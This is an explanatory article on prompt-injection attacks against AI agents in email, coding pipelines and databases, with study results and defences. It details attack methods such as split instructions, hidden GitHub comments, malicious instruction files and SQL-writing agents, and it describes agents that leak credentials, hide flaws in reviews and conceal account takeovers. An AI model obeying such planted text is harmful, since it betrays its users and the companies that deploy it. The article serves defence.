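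Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia doesn't describe what the patch changed. Closing the gaps in the link and image filters would stop this leak, but Copilot could still take instructions from a stranger's email.

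### A contest among human attackers

EchoLeak shows that such an attack can work, but not how many attempts fail. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) collected both failed and successful attempts in a public challenge that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant running on either Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

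Each attacker's email had to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. In two of the four set-ups, the simulated user asked for a summary of the two or ten latest emails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two, the user asked about a named topic, and the attack could work only if the search returned the attacker's email. The last set-up also required the assistant to copy a profit forecast from someone else's email. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps each attempt had completed, but they couldn't see the assistant's output.

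In the first phase, about 362,000 of 371,000 emails reached the top of the search or the list of recent mail, so retrieval was hardly an obstacle for people who knew the topic. About half the emails then set off a detector. Only 3,000, under 1% of all attempts, evaded detection and produced exactly the right tool call. Another 21,400 produced the right call but set off a detector. The detectors therefore caught roughly seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Flagged emails were about seven times as likely to work on the model as unflagged ones, so participants often had to weaken an attack to hide it.

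The rate per attempt overstates how well the defences worked against a persistent team. The next table gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in the set-up with the profit forecast and, across all four set-ups, the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
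| Text classifier trained to spot injections | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting, which marks email text and tells the model not to obey it | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker, which checks how the model's activations change as it reads | 44% | 159 |
| A second language model acting as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of these together | 17% | not reported |

When Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the first-phase attacks that had triggered the tool, the judge caught 99.4% of them and the text classifiers caught 60 to 68%. A third of the teams had still got past the judge, because they could keep trying. Sending the shop 500 strange emails would probably attract attention, but an attacker could practice on a similar assistant first.

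The text classifiers performed poorly because email, like the web, is full of legitimate requests. One successful attack read like a note from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent at once and offered pizza and beer in return. To tell such an attack from real office mail, a detector must determine whether the request is meant for the human or the assistant, and whether it relates to what the user asked for.

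In the second phase, nobody defeated GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. The organisers had changed several defences at once and dropped the two set-ups that required a search, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Attacks from the contest still worked on newer models when replayed unchanged, succeeding in 47% of attempts against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest, without revising any that failed. Ninety of the 500 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

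### An instruction in two pieces

Most detectors look for an instruction in the text they check. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would assemble an instruction that no single passage contained. The researchers split the attacker's instruction into two fragments, hid them in about 8,000 tokens of filler, and added a cue to find and combine them. After each failure, one language model assessed the agent's run and another rewrote the fragments and the cue. Each search for a working attack could take up to 129 runs.

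The researchers tried this on seven models in simulated versions of email, the code host GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. Each environment had three ordinary user tasks with nine attacker goals apiece, which makes 27 scenarios per environment and 81 per model. For comparison, they ran fixed fragments that they never revised, a search that kept the instruction whole, and three published search methods called TAP, AgentVigil and IterInject. These are the average success rates per scenario:

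| Attack | Email | GitHub | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments, revised after failures | 69.8% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Fragments, never revised | 1.6% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Whole instruction, revised after failures | 31.7% | 50.8% | 15.9% |
| TAP | 24.3% | 37.0% | 17.5% |
| AgentVigil | 37.0% | 40.2% | 12.7% |
| IterInject | 30.2% | 49.2% | 18.5% |

Email has the highest rate of the three environments in the top row, but every other attack did best on GitHub. Slack has the lowest rate in every row, though this may reflect the three tasks chosen for it more than anything about chat. The choice of model mattered far more than the environment. Revised fragments succeeded in 8.6% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Luna and 91.4% against Gemma 4 31B. The attacker could rehearse on the exact agent under attack, and Lee and colleagues left tests against stronger defences to future work.

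Attackers can hide an instruction by splitting it into fragments and placing them in filler text. On four of the models, the fragments never worked without filler but succeeded in 75% of scenarios with it. A whole instruction in the same filler succeeded in 25%. The attack also worked in 41 to 48% of scenarios when the fragments arrived in separate tool results, though the researchers repeated the fragments and added an introductory hint in that test. A filter that checks each email on its own could therefore pass two emails that form an instruction only when the agent reads both.

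### False records

An agent that reads outsiders' documents can do damage even if it has no tool for sending or changing anything. Manufacturers and importers have begun using language models to turn supplier documents into standard records, such as hazard summaries or customs codes. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacked five models on six tasks of this kind. Each planted instruction was to falsify a value, leave something out, reveal confidential details, break the required format or do something else entirely.

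The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). But in half of the trials, the researchers added the malicious text to the end of the prompt, where an outside supplier normally can't write. When they hid it in the document, 57.0% of attempts succeeded. Across both placements, success rates ranged from 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

Falsification worked best on every task. It succeeded in all of GPT-4o's trials and in 45% of Claude's, although Claude resisted nearly all the other attacks. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like a normal request, since users often ask a model to correct a figure.

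A program judged whether each attack succeeded by searching the output for telltale text, so it may have counted some warnings as successful attacks. In one procurement task, Claude reported an attempt to cut a quoted price to one cent and kept the real price of $11,040. In another task, its warning about a confidential reference number included the number. The researchers also wrote the documents, so the attack success rate for real paperwork is uncertain.

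A dishonest supplier can put a false figure in a specification without prompt injection, but an injection lets the document show one figure to a human checker and give the model another. If the shop's agent copies a battery's safety rating from such a document into a product listing, rereading the document may not reveal the error. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, which for the shop could mean looking up the rating in the certifier's register.

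### Filtering senders, separating tasks and reviewing drafts

Sender filtering works well for calendars. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the email. The stricter settings keep out strangers, but not a former partner or a colleague with a grudge. Google also warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to people that they aren't in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues expect this to put some users off the setting.

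A shop's support inbox has to accept mail from strangers, so the shop can't filter it by sender. Even where such filtering is possible, a trusted address guarantees little about the text, since an honest employee may forward a malicious email or quote it in a reply. The harness could instead label outside text wherever it appears and keep it out of searches that also return internal files. Ravia similarly argues that an email from outside an organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it. An assistant with that rule would be safer, but it couldn't compare a supplier's emailed offer with the company's own budget.

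To separate reading from sending, one agent reads the mail and another, which never sees it, takes the action. This helps only if little can pass between them. Gemini already kept each specialised agent's context private, but the calendar agent's output still carried the planted title to the agent in charge. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o ran the key-stealing script in 2 to 4% of runs when it worked alone and in 72 to 80% when several agents shared the job. They had adapted the attack to the group, so the comparison isn't exact. Their explanation is that the agent running the code saw only a request from a teammate. A reading agent that can pass on only an order number and one of five request types gives an attacker much less room to insert instructions than one that writes a summary.

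Requiring a person to send the agent's drafts is a good defence against messages to the wrong people. If an email tricks the shop's agent into forwarding confidential mail, an employee sees an unexpected draft to an unknown address. A bad link in an otherwise sensible reply is easier to miss. In the Enron tests, up to 84% of runs with GPT-4o produced an email containing the attacker's phishing link, and a draft would have contained it too. The draft window also has to block remote images. Otherwise, loading one could leak data, as in EchoLeak, before anyone presses "send".

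At 20,000 emails a month, the shop's staff would have to check about 900 drafts every working day. The shop might therefore let the agent send routine replies itself, but only to the sender's address. That rule stops mass mailings, but an attacker who emails the shop could still receive secrets in the reply. The harness also has to limit what the agent can read while it writes, for instance to the orders linked to that customer's verified account.

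## Code execution and the reach of a general-purpose tool

The shop can limit its email tool to replying to the sender, because that tool does only a few things. The script runner it gave the agent for calculations is harder to limit, because scripts can also read files, open network connections and start other programs.

Programmers deliberately let coding agents read a software project, edit its files and run commands in a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The source is whatever strangers can get the agent to read, and the sink is the shell. A company can limit each separately. If an agent reads bug reports from anyone but can only label them, somebody who hijacks it can do little damage. An agent with a powerful shell is much safer if it reads only text written by the company's own staff.

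### Who writes what a coding agent reads

Many software projects are on GitHub, a site where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public project, comment on one, or send a pull request (a proposed code change with a description). Some projects use agents to label new issues or review pull requests, and these agents read text written by outsiders. Agents also read text written by a project's maintainers when visitors use them to read its README, the introductory file, so a malicious README endangers people who want to use the project.

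Coding agents also read text that few people think of as a message. They may open the source code of third-party packages the project downloads, and they read the output of each command they run, including error messages. A fake error message can be effective because fixing errors is part of the agent's job, and installing a supposedly missing program looks like a normal fix.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how often people hide instructions on GitHub. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but most agents receive in full. Two language models sorted the results, a program removed text copied from the projects' own templates, and the researchers checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They found 2,281 hidden texts meant for AI agents. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about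 one per 3.3 million items searched.

That average is misleading for prominent projects. Google's Gemini CLI received four of the attacks, and 19 of the 43 were in repositories belonging to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a few similar companies. Nine attacks named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's workflow files. The most common goal was to steal credentials (19 attacks). In another 16, the attacker tried to get the agent to do something for them, though 11 of these came from one account trying to get agents to promote its repositories. In the other eight, the attacker tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request.

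Blocking new accounts would have stopped very few of these attacks. Among the 35 whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, and only two were less than a month old. Removing HTML comments before the agent reads an item works better. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the comments were removed, no model carried out any. But removing comments doesn't stop attacks that use visible instructions, which the census didn't include.

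A coding agent can't simply ignore instructions from strangers, as one of the attacks shows. The owner of a small game bot has a coding agent implement features that players request through GitHub issues. One player requests a new command that would also secretly award them a million points. The agent's job is to follow strangers' requests, so it has to judge which parts of this one the owner would want.

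### The argument that code is safer to read

An attacker can put instructions for an agent in a program's comments, quoted text and variable names. The language's grammar leaves few other places for them, because a compiler rejects an English sentence where it expects a statement. There would be good reason to consider code safer to read than email if the agent received only the parsed program, with its comments and quoted text removed and its variable names replaced by numbers.

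The grammar of code restricts only part of what an attacker can write for a coding agent to read. Coding agents read files as text, and developers want them to read the comments because the comments explain the code. A repository also contains prose in its documentation, error messages, discussions and descriptions of past changes.

Coding agents look for an instruction file, called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md depending on the vendor, in which a project's owners explain how they want the agent to work. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a stranger supplies this file. They ran automated review workflows from four AI providers on temporary GitHub repositories. The workflows download the proposed change before the agent starts, so if a stranger has added an instruction file to the pull request, the harness loads it as guidance from the owners.

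Among models that had fallen for at least one such file, the file succeeded in 10 of 14 comparisons where the same text in the pull request's description failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 didn't fall for any of the files. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions doesn't solve the problem if the harness presents a stranger's file as the owner's.

One of the planted files caused harm without a shell. Its text, addressed to the reviewing agent, said that a separate team checked comparisons in security code, and the same pull request contained a flawed comparison of that kind. Claude reported that the comparison was fine, though it had flagged the flaw in a run without the file. If the maintainers rely on the agent's review, the flaw may end up in the product.

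Filtering is also difficult because projects hide instructions for their own agents. These made up 1,519 of the texts Nakibly and Babo found. In one project, for example, an agent leaves a hidden note claiming a task so that other agents don't start on it. Such notes became about five times as common in new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. In ten projects, 47 of the notes recorded an approval or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment can write a note in the same format. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, but they didn't test whether the projects' software checks who wrote a note.

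### Why one shell stands in for many tools

A general-purpose tool can give an agent many abilities, even though it is only one entry in the agent's list of tools. Suppose the shop's agent can look up orders, pay refunds of up to £100 and run shell commands. If the payment provider's key is in a file that the shell can read, the agent can write a short script that contacts the provider directly. The £100 limit would not apply to the script, because the limit is a check inside the refund tool.

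The shell can replace other tools in the same way. The agent can use it to query a database with a password from a configuration file, or to fetch web pages if the network connection is open. It may also be able to send email with a saved login. If a program it needs is missing, the agent can often install it.

Two agents with identical tool lists can therefore have access to very different things. Removing the browser tool may achieve little if the agent still has a shell with internet access. A narrow tool restricts the agent only if the agent can't use the shell to bypass it. The shop could run the refund tool on a separate machine and keep the payment key there, so that the agent could pay refunds only through the tool.

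Unit 42 used an investment assistant to demonstrate the problem. The assistant's code interpreter was meant for drawing charts and ran in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Developers often share a folder between the container and the host computer to exchange files. In one scenario, the attacker used the interpreter to read credentials left in the shared folder. In another, the attacker obtained an access token for the application's cloud account.

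The attackers in these scenarios were users of the assistant, so the injections were direct. An agent that obeyed text planted on a web page could misuse the interpreter in the same way. Unit 42 built the assistant on two agent frameworks and attributed most of the weaknesses to design and configuration, because they appeared in both versions.

A shell's reach is also hard to measure in a simulation. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 possible attack routes on real GitHub workflows, and 14 worked. They compared these results with the predictions of three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. The best benchmark missed ten working attacks and wrongly predicted success for eight that failed, while the other two missed all 14. A simulated shell found no credential because nobody had put one in the simulation, but on the real machine the software that downloads the code had saved one. None of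 the benchmarks was designed for this setting, but the comparison shows that a test is a poor measure of a shell's reach if it leaves out the rest of the machine.

### A calculator, a developer's machine and a build pipeline

Some chat assistants use a code interpreter much like a calculator. In the safest version, the code runs in a fresh sandbox that has no network access or credentials and contains only files the user has supplied. A hijacked agent can still give a wrong answer or misuse the contents of those files, but the interpreter gives it no access to anything else. Such a sandbox would be enough for the shop's refund calculations.

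Unless something restricts it, an agent on a developer's own machine can usually use the developer's files, saved logins and access to the company's servers. It also reads whatever the task leads it to, such as the documentation of an unfamiliar package. But the developer is nearby and may notice if the agent does something odd.

Build pipelines, which test and publish software automatically, often run with nobody watching. A stranger can start an agent in the pipeline by opening an issue or a pull request, and the agent may have credentials that let it change the project. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's agent for such pipelines, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. These counts don't measure how many of the agents respond to strangers.

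Cline, which makes a coding agent, used Claude to sort incoming issues. Willison (2026) points out that the workflow gave Claude a shell, ran whenever anyone opened an issue and inserted the issue's title into the prompt. A title that looked like an error message could get Claude to install a package of the attacker's choice. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that an attacker could then reach the separate workflows that published Cline's software and steal their credentials. The weakness existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. A tool that could only add labels would have done most of the sorting, so Claude didn't need a general-purpose shell.

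### What advisory counts measure

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (June 2026) surveys 53 agent projects on GitHub. Of these, 28 are coding agents, including the five fastest-growing projects, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The survey also counted security advisories, which are public notices of product flaws. The table shows the five projects with the most advisories. Its star counts, the number of GitHub users who bookmarked each project, come from Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools*.

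| Project | What it is | Advisories | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 | about 183,000 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 | about 110,000 |
| AutoGPT | General agent framework | 15 | about 183,000 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 | about 137,000 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 | not reported |

An advisory appears only after somebody finds a flaw and gets it published, so a project with no advisories may be secure or may not have been examined. Popular projects attract more people who look for flaws, and a company that handles reports well may publish more advisories than one that ignores them. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports that OWASP links the number of advisories to adoption and community activity as well as to autonomy.

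Popularity only partly explains the number of advisories. n8n and AutoGPT have about the same number of stars, but n8n has almost four times as many advisories. Its longer history may be part of the reason, since n8n had been in development for six years. Advisories can also describe ordinary bugs unrelated to planted text.

Help Net Security calls coding agents the "epicenter" of the new attack data. The growth figures support this better than the advisory counts do, because only two of the five projects in the table are coding agents. The figures are from April 2026 and go out of date quickly. Seven of the projects were releasing new versions at least once a day, so a security review of one version may soon describe software that few people still run.

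### Lists of permitted and forbidden commands

A harness can check each command against a list before the shell runs it. A denylist contains the commands the agent may not run, and an allowlist contains those it may run without asking. Two advisories from early 2026 show how each kind of list can fail.

The shell tool in MS-Agent, an agent framework from ModelScope, checked each command against a denylist of forbidden patterns. According to CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), an attacker could plant text in a document that the agent was asked to analyse and get it to run a harmful command that the patterns didn't match. A shell accepts many ways of writing the same command, and whoever writes a denylist has to anticipate all of them. CERT/CC obtained neither a patch nor a statement from the vendor. It recommended strict allowlists, stronger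 isolation and minimal permissions, and advised people to use MS-Agent only with content that they trust or have checked, which would rule out a lot of useful work for a coding agent.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, already had an allowlist. But in versions before 2.3, some commands built into the shell could run without being on the list and without the user's approval, according to the US government's record of the flaw (NVD, *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*). An attacker could use them to change settings that affect how trusted commands behave. A developer might then approve a familiar command and run the attacker's code (Docker, 2026). GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January, but rated the possible technical impact "total" (MITRE, *CVE-2026-22708*, 2026).

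Cursor closed this gap, but a more general problem remains. A list normally checks the text of a command, but the command's effect also depends on the files and settings it uses. For example, a command that runs a project's tests will execute whatever code the tests contain. If the agent can edit the tests and run them without approval, an allowlist containing only that command still lets the agent run almost any code.

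An allowlist is still a better choice than a denylist, because it blocks commands that nobody thought of. It works best when each entry is a small program that does one thing, such as calculating the total of an order, but an agent limited to such programs no longer has a general-purpose tool.

### Sandboxes, network limits, credentials and approval

A sandbox can block a harmful command without recognising it as harmful. If the operating system refuses access to a file, the agent's wording and reasons don't matter. This makes a sandbox more dependable than a list of commands, provided nobody has put secrets inside it. Sandboxes can also have flaws, as Help Net Security reports about the one in OpenAI's Codex.

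Cutting off the network protects a calculator well, but most coding agents need to download packages and contact the site that hosts the code. The harness could allow connections only to those sites, which would probably have blocked the six attacks in the GitHub census that sent data to outside collection services. It would not have stopped some of the thefts in *GitInject*, in which the agent put the secret into its public review comment. A review agent has to post reviews, so the harness would also need to check the comments for secrets.

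Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against nine attacks that arrived through pull requests. They chose only attacks that worked without a defence, so the results are useful for comparing defences but don't show how often attacks succeed in general. They also checked whether the agent could still do five legitimate review tasks.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
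|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't store the repository credential with the downloaded code | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict tools, including the shell | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, from the download | 4 | 3 |
| The three measures above together | 4 | 2 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge changes | 4 | 9 |
| The three measures together, for trusted authors only | 3 | 0 |

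Not storing the credential had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason to store it. Restricting the shell stopped the thefts that relied on it, but four attacks on the agent's judgement still worked, because they only required the agent to overlook a flaw. Another attack, which ran up the project's bill for using the model, didn't need a shell either.

Running the agent only for trusted authors blocked every attack, since all nine came from outsiders. But this restriction makes the agent much less useful to a project that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' work. It also doesn't help if someone has already merged a malicious instruction file.

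Short-lived credentials limit the damage after a theft. Cline's maintainers removed the vulnerable workflow about half an hour after Khan published his findings on 9 February, but an attacker had a publishing token that still worked eight days later. On 17 February, the attacker released a tampered version of Cline's command-line program, as the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows. The release installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. People downloaded the release about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

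Cline then revoked the token and added support for OpenID Connect, which can give each publishing run a temporary credential. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless to an attacker who waited a week, but an attacker could still have used it immediately. A credential's permissions therefore matter as well as its lifetime. Khan notes that the credentials for Cline's nightly test releases had the same access as those for its normal releases.

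Human approval can come before the agent starts or before it runs individual commands. Isbarov and colleagues point out that a maintainer can prevent the attack by refusing to start the agent on a malicious pull request, but agreeing exposes the agent to it again. Approving individual commands lets the agent do routine work, but the developer has to understand what each command will do. The Cursor flaw shows that developers can't always tell this from reading the command, and a developer who sees dozens of requests a day will probably stop reading them closely.

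The harness also has to enforce the approval. Nakibly and Babo found a README telling coding agents to run a long sequence of downloads and training steps without asking the user for confirmation. If an agent asks only because its model has learned to, a planted instruction may make it stop asking. Text in a README can't override a harness that holds back the command until a person responds.

Approval is probably most useful for a few actions whose effects are easy to describe, such as publishing a new version of the shop's website. The pipeline that publishes the site can keep its credentials on a machine that the issue-sorting agent never uses, and run only when an employee starts it.

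## Database queries and rows written by strangers

Nobody outside a shop can log in to its order database, but customers write much of what it holds. The shop's software sets the prices, order numbers and delivery dates, but the database also stores whatever customers type as their names, delivery notes, reviews and support tickets. When an employee asks an AI agent to go through today's tickets, the agent runs a query that brings the customers' text into its context along with the order numbers.

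### Stored instructions, harmful queries and classical SQL injection

People often confuse two attacks on an agent like this. In a stored-row injection, an outsider plants an instruction in a database field, and the agent reads it later while working for someone else. For example, a ticket might contain an instruction to report that there are no open complaints. In a harmful-query attack, somebody gets the agent to write a database command that reads or changes data it shouldn't. A customer could try this in the shop's chat window by asking for everyone's phone numbers.

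The attacks can occur together, as when a planted ticket leads the agent to write a harmful query. Either can also occur alone, since the agent can produce the false report about complaints without running another query, and the request in the chat window works without a planted row.

Both resemble classical SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent by fixing the command in advance and keeping the visitor's text separate from it. If the shop's website saves tickets this way, the database stores whatever a customer types as text and doesn't run it as part of the command.

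Parameterised queries do not protect against a stored instruction. The website correctly saves the malicious ticket as text, and the database later returns that text unchanged. The harm begins when the model reads it, after the query has run.

Parameterised queries don't help against harmful queries if the model chooses the tables, columns and conditions itself, because there is then no command written in advance to protect. A query for every customer's address is well formed, and nothing in it shows whether an employee or an attacker wanted it.

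*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, lists parameterised queries as one countermeasure to malicious SQL from a model. These queries work if programmers write the commands and the model only fills in values, but then the model no longer writes the query.

According to *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026), the model in such attacks usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the underlying weakness. This describes harmful queries well and suggests that database permissions can limit them. It fits the false report about complaints less well, because the database works correctly in that case.

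### The first systematic study

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of these attacks, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a job marketplace with a chatbot that used Langchain, a framework that connects language models to other software. Langchain gave the model the user's question and a description of the tables, ran the SQL the model wrote, and passed the results back to the model for an answer. The database account could read and change everything in the database.

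The researchers tested a simple chatbot that could run one query per question and an agent that could run several. They repeated each attack 30 times on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later tried four kinds of defence on an online bookshop. The table shows each attack's success rate per attempt and the defences that stopped it.

| What the attacker wanted | Where the instruction was | One-query chatbot | Agent | What stopped it |
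|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100% | 100% | Read-only database role |
| Change a user's record | Chat | 100% | 100% | Read-only database role |
| Read a whole table | Chat | 100% | 100% | Rewriting the query, or loading the user's data in advance |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbade it | Chat | 100% | 100% | Read-only database role |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbade it | Chat | 100% | 100% | Rewriting the query, or loading the user's data in advance |
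| Make the chatbot deny that there were any jobs | Stored row | 100% | 60% | A second model that checks query results |
| Change a user's email address, then answer normally | Stored row | Not possible | 100% | Read-only database role, or the second model |

The last attack depended on the agent being able to run several queries. The attacker put the instruction in a job description. When another user asked about the available jobs, the agent read the description, changed a victim's email address to the attacker's, and then answered the question without mentioning the malicious job. This change could let the attacker take over the victim's account.

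The rates are weak evidence about today's models. Pedro and colleagues also ran the model at its least random setting, so 30 successes are closer to one success repeated than to 30 separate ones. GPT-4 was the most robust of the other models they tried, and they couldn't get it to change the email address. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the address, but then either revealed the attack in their answer or kept repeating the change.

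The last column is less dated, because a database enforces its permissions the same way whichever model writes the query. The false answer about jobs got past every database permission, and only the second model stopped it. That model added about 0.4 seconds per question, and an attacker can try to fool it too.

Query rewriting is an early form of a defence that is very important for the shop. A program replaces each sensitive table in the model's query with a smaller one that contains only the current user's rows. If the model queries all email addresses, the database returns only that user's address.

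### Agents that write SQL in 2026

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested newer models on DB-GPT, an open-source agent for data analysis, and also tested two commercial services. For each type of attack they wrote 25 texts, five versions for each of five databases, and didn't revise them after seeing the results. Several attack types relied on planted data, and the table covers three of them. One planted SQL in a field in the hope that the agent would include it in its next query, another planted a false claim that the user had wider access, and another planted a false fact or a false rule for the analysis. The success rates are per attempt:

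| Model or service | Planted SQL | False claim of access | False fact or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in DB-GPT | 44% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 in DB-GPT | 48% | 16% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash in DB-GPT | 24% | 4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in DB-GPT | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Google's BigQuery agent | 24% | 0% | 8% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Each cell covers only 25 texts, so the gap between 24% and 48% is six texts and the order of the models is uncertain. The columns also have different criteria for success. Planted SQL counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, even on only one answer. A false fact counted only if the agent's figure came within 10% of the attacker's target. The agents also often didn't read the field that contained the false fact.

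Databricks blocked every attempt with planted SQL, often citing the policy it had to follow, but it was much easier to mislead with documents. When the attacker put a false rule or a forged policy in a file instead of a table, the two commercial services adopted it in 80 to 88% of attempts. An agent that refuses to run planted SQL may therefore still give an employee the attacker's figures.

A company might try to limit the agent by describing the user's permissions in the prompt. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei et al., 2026) tested this on 21,502 combinations of a question and a role, drawn from 53 databases. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. Many systems, especially those with open-weight models, often wrote forbidden queries, even though nobody was attacking them. Sometimes a model correctly recognized that the role forbade something and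 wrote the forbidden query anyway. Fei and colleagues want the database to keep enforcing permissions. They treat the model's compliance as a matter of usefulness, because a user gets no answer from a query that the database rejects.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a design in which a model writes the query but no model reads the rows that come back, so instructions stored in the database can't influence one. The user can still ask for something harmful. The design would suit a shop employee who wants a chart of late parcels by courier, because ordinary code can draw the chart. It can't work for answering tickets, because the model has to read them.

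### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases for software developers, publishes a connector based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could leak private data through this connector. Willison (2025) quotes its account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

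A developer asks the agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, queries a private table and writes the results into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computer or a flaw in the database. The agent performs every step through one connector, which can read private data, return text from strangers and write where strangers can read.

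PostgreSQL's row-level security limits which rows of a table each role can see. General Analysis wrote that the connector used a role that bypasses these limits. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes the word "bypass" and says that the limits remain fully enforced, but adds that the connector may have higher privileges, as it did here. The two accounts hardly conflict, because the database applied its rules correctly and those rules exempted the connector's role.

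Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company had already tried wrapping query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live data of a real business. Developers who are building an application can follow this advice by using invented customers, but the shop can't, because its agent answers questions about real orders.

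*When AI Has Root*, by Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, calls the write to the ticket the worst step and recommends read-only mode, which would have blocked that write in the demonstration. Supabase warns that a planted instruction can still expose private data in read-only mode, because the agent can read the data and include it in an answer. Whether the attacker sees that answer depends on the agent's other tools. Supabase now recommends turning read-only mode on by default. In that mode, the agent's queries run as a database user that can only read.

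### Trend Micro's support tickets

Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, published by the security vendor Trend Micro in 2026, describes a similar demonstration with an agent that sorts support tickets and has access to a company's database. One malicious ticket gets the agent to post every login token in the database to a public comment thread. Another gets it to encrypt every customer's email address with a key that only the attacker has. The second attack resembles ransomware, but the attacker doesn't install a program because the agent uses the database's own encryption function.

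Screenshots show the results of both attacks but not how many attempts failed. Park's chart of results for 13 models covers a different attack, which hides text in a passport image. Trend Micro also sells security products, and Park's claim that the reader's agent "is already compromised" goes well beyond what was demonstrated.

A PostgreSQL connector on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, was advertised as read-only, but a flaw let queries bypass this restriction. The flaw was still there more than a year after someone had published the details. People had downloaded the connector over 100,000 times, though downloads don't measure how many businesses used it with live data. Trend Micro reported the problem to Docker in January 2026, and the connector disappeared from the site shortly afterwards.

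Park argues that planted text makes such old flaws easier to exploit, because an agent will write whatever SQL a ticket describes. Previously, an attacker needed a way to send the database a query. This seems a good reason to treat the agent's queries as if a stranger had written them.

Park also writes that role-based permissions control which tables an agent can use but not which rows. That is true of basic table permissions, but PostgreSQL's row-level security can restrict which rows an agent can use, so a company can close part of this gap.

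### One ticket under three database roles

Suppose a customer sends the shop a ticket about a late parcel. Further down in the ticket, the customer asks the agent to copy other customers' addresses into its reply, mark the sender's order as refunded, and leave the ticket out of the daily summary. If the agent obeys, what happens depends largely on the database role its queries run under.

**An administrator role** lets the agent read every address, change the order and omit the ticket. A longer ticket could also make it delete the order history or give another account more permissions. In PostgreSQL, the highest administrator role can even read files on the database server and start programs there. A query tool with that role is effectively a shell, so removing the agent's script runner would achieve little.

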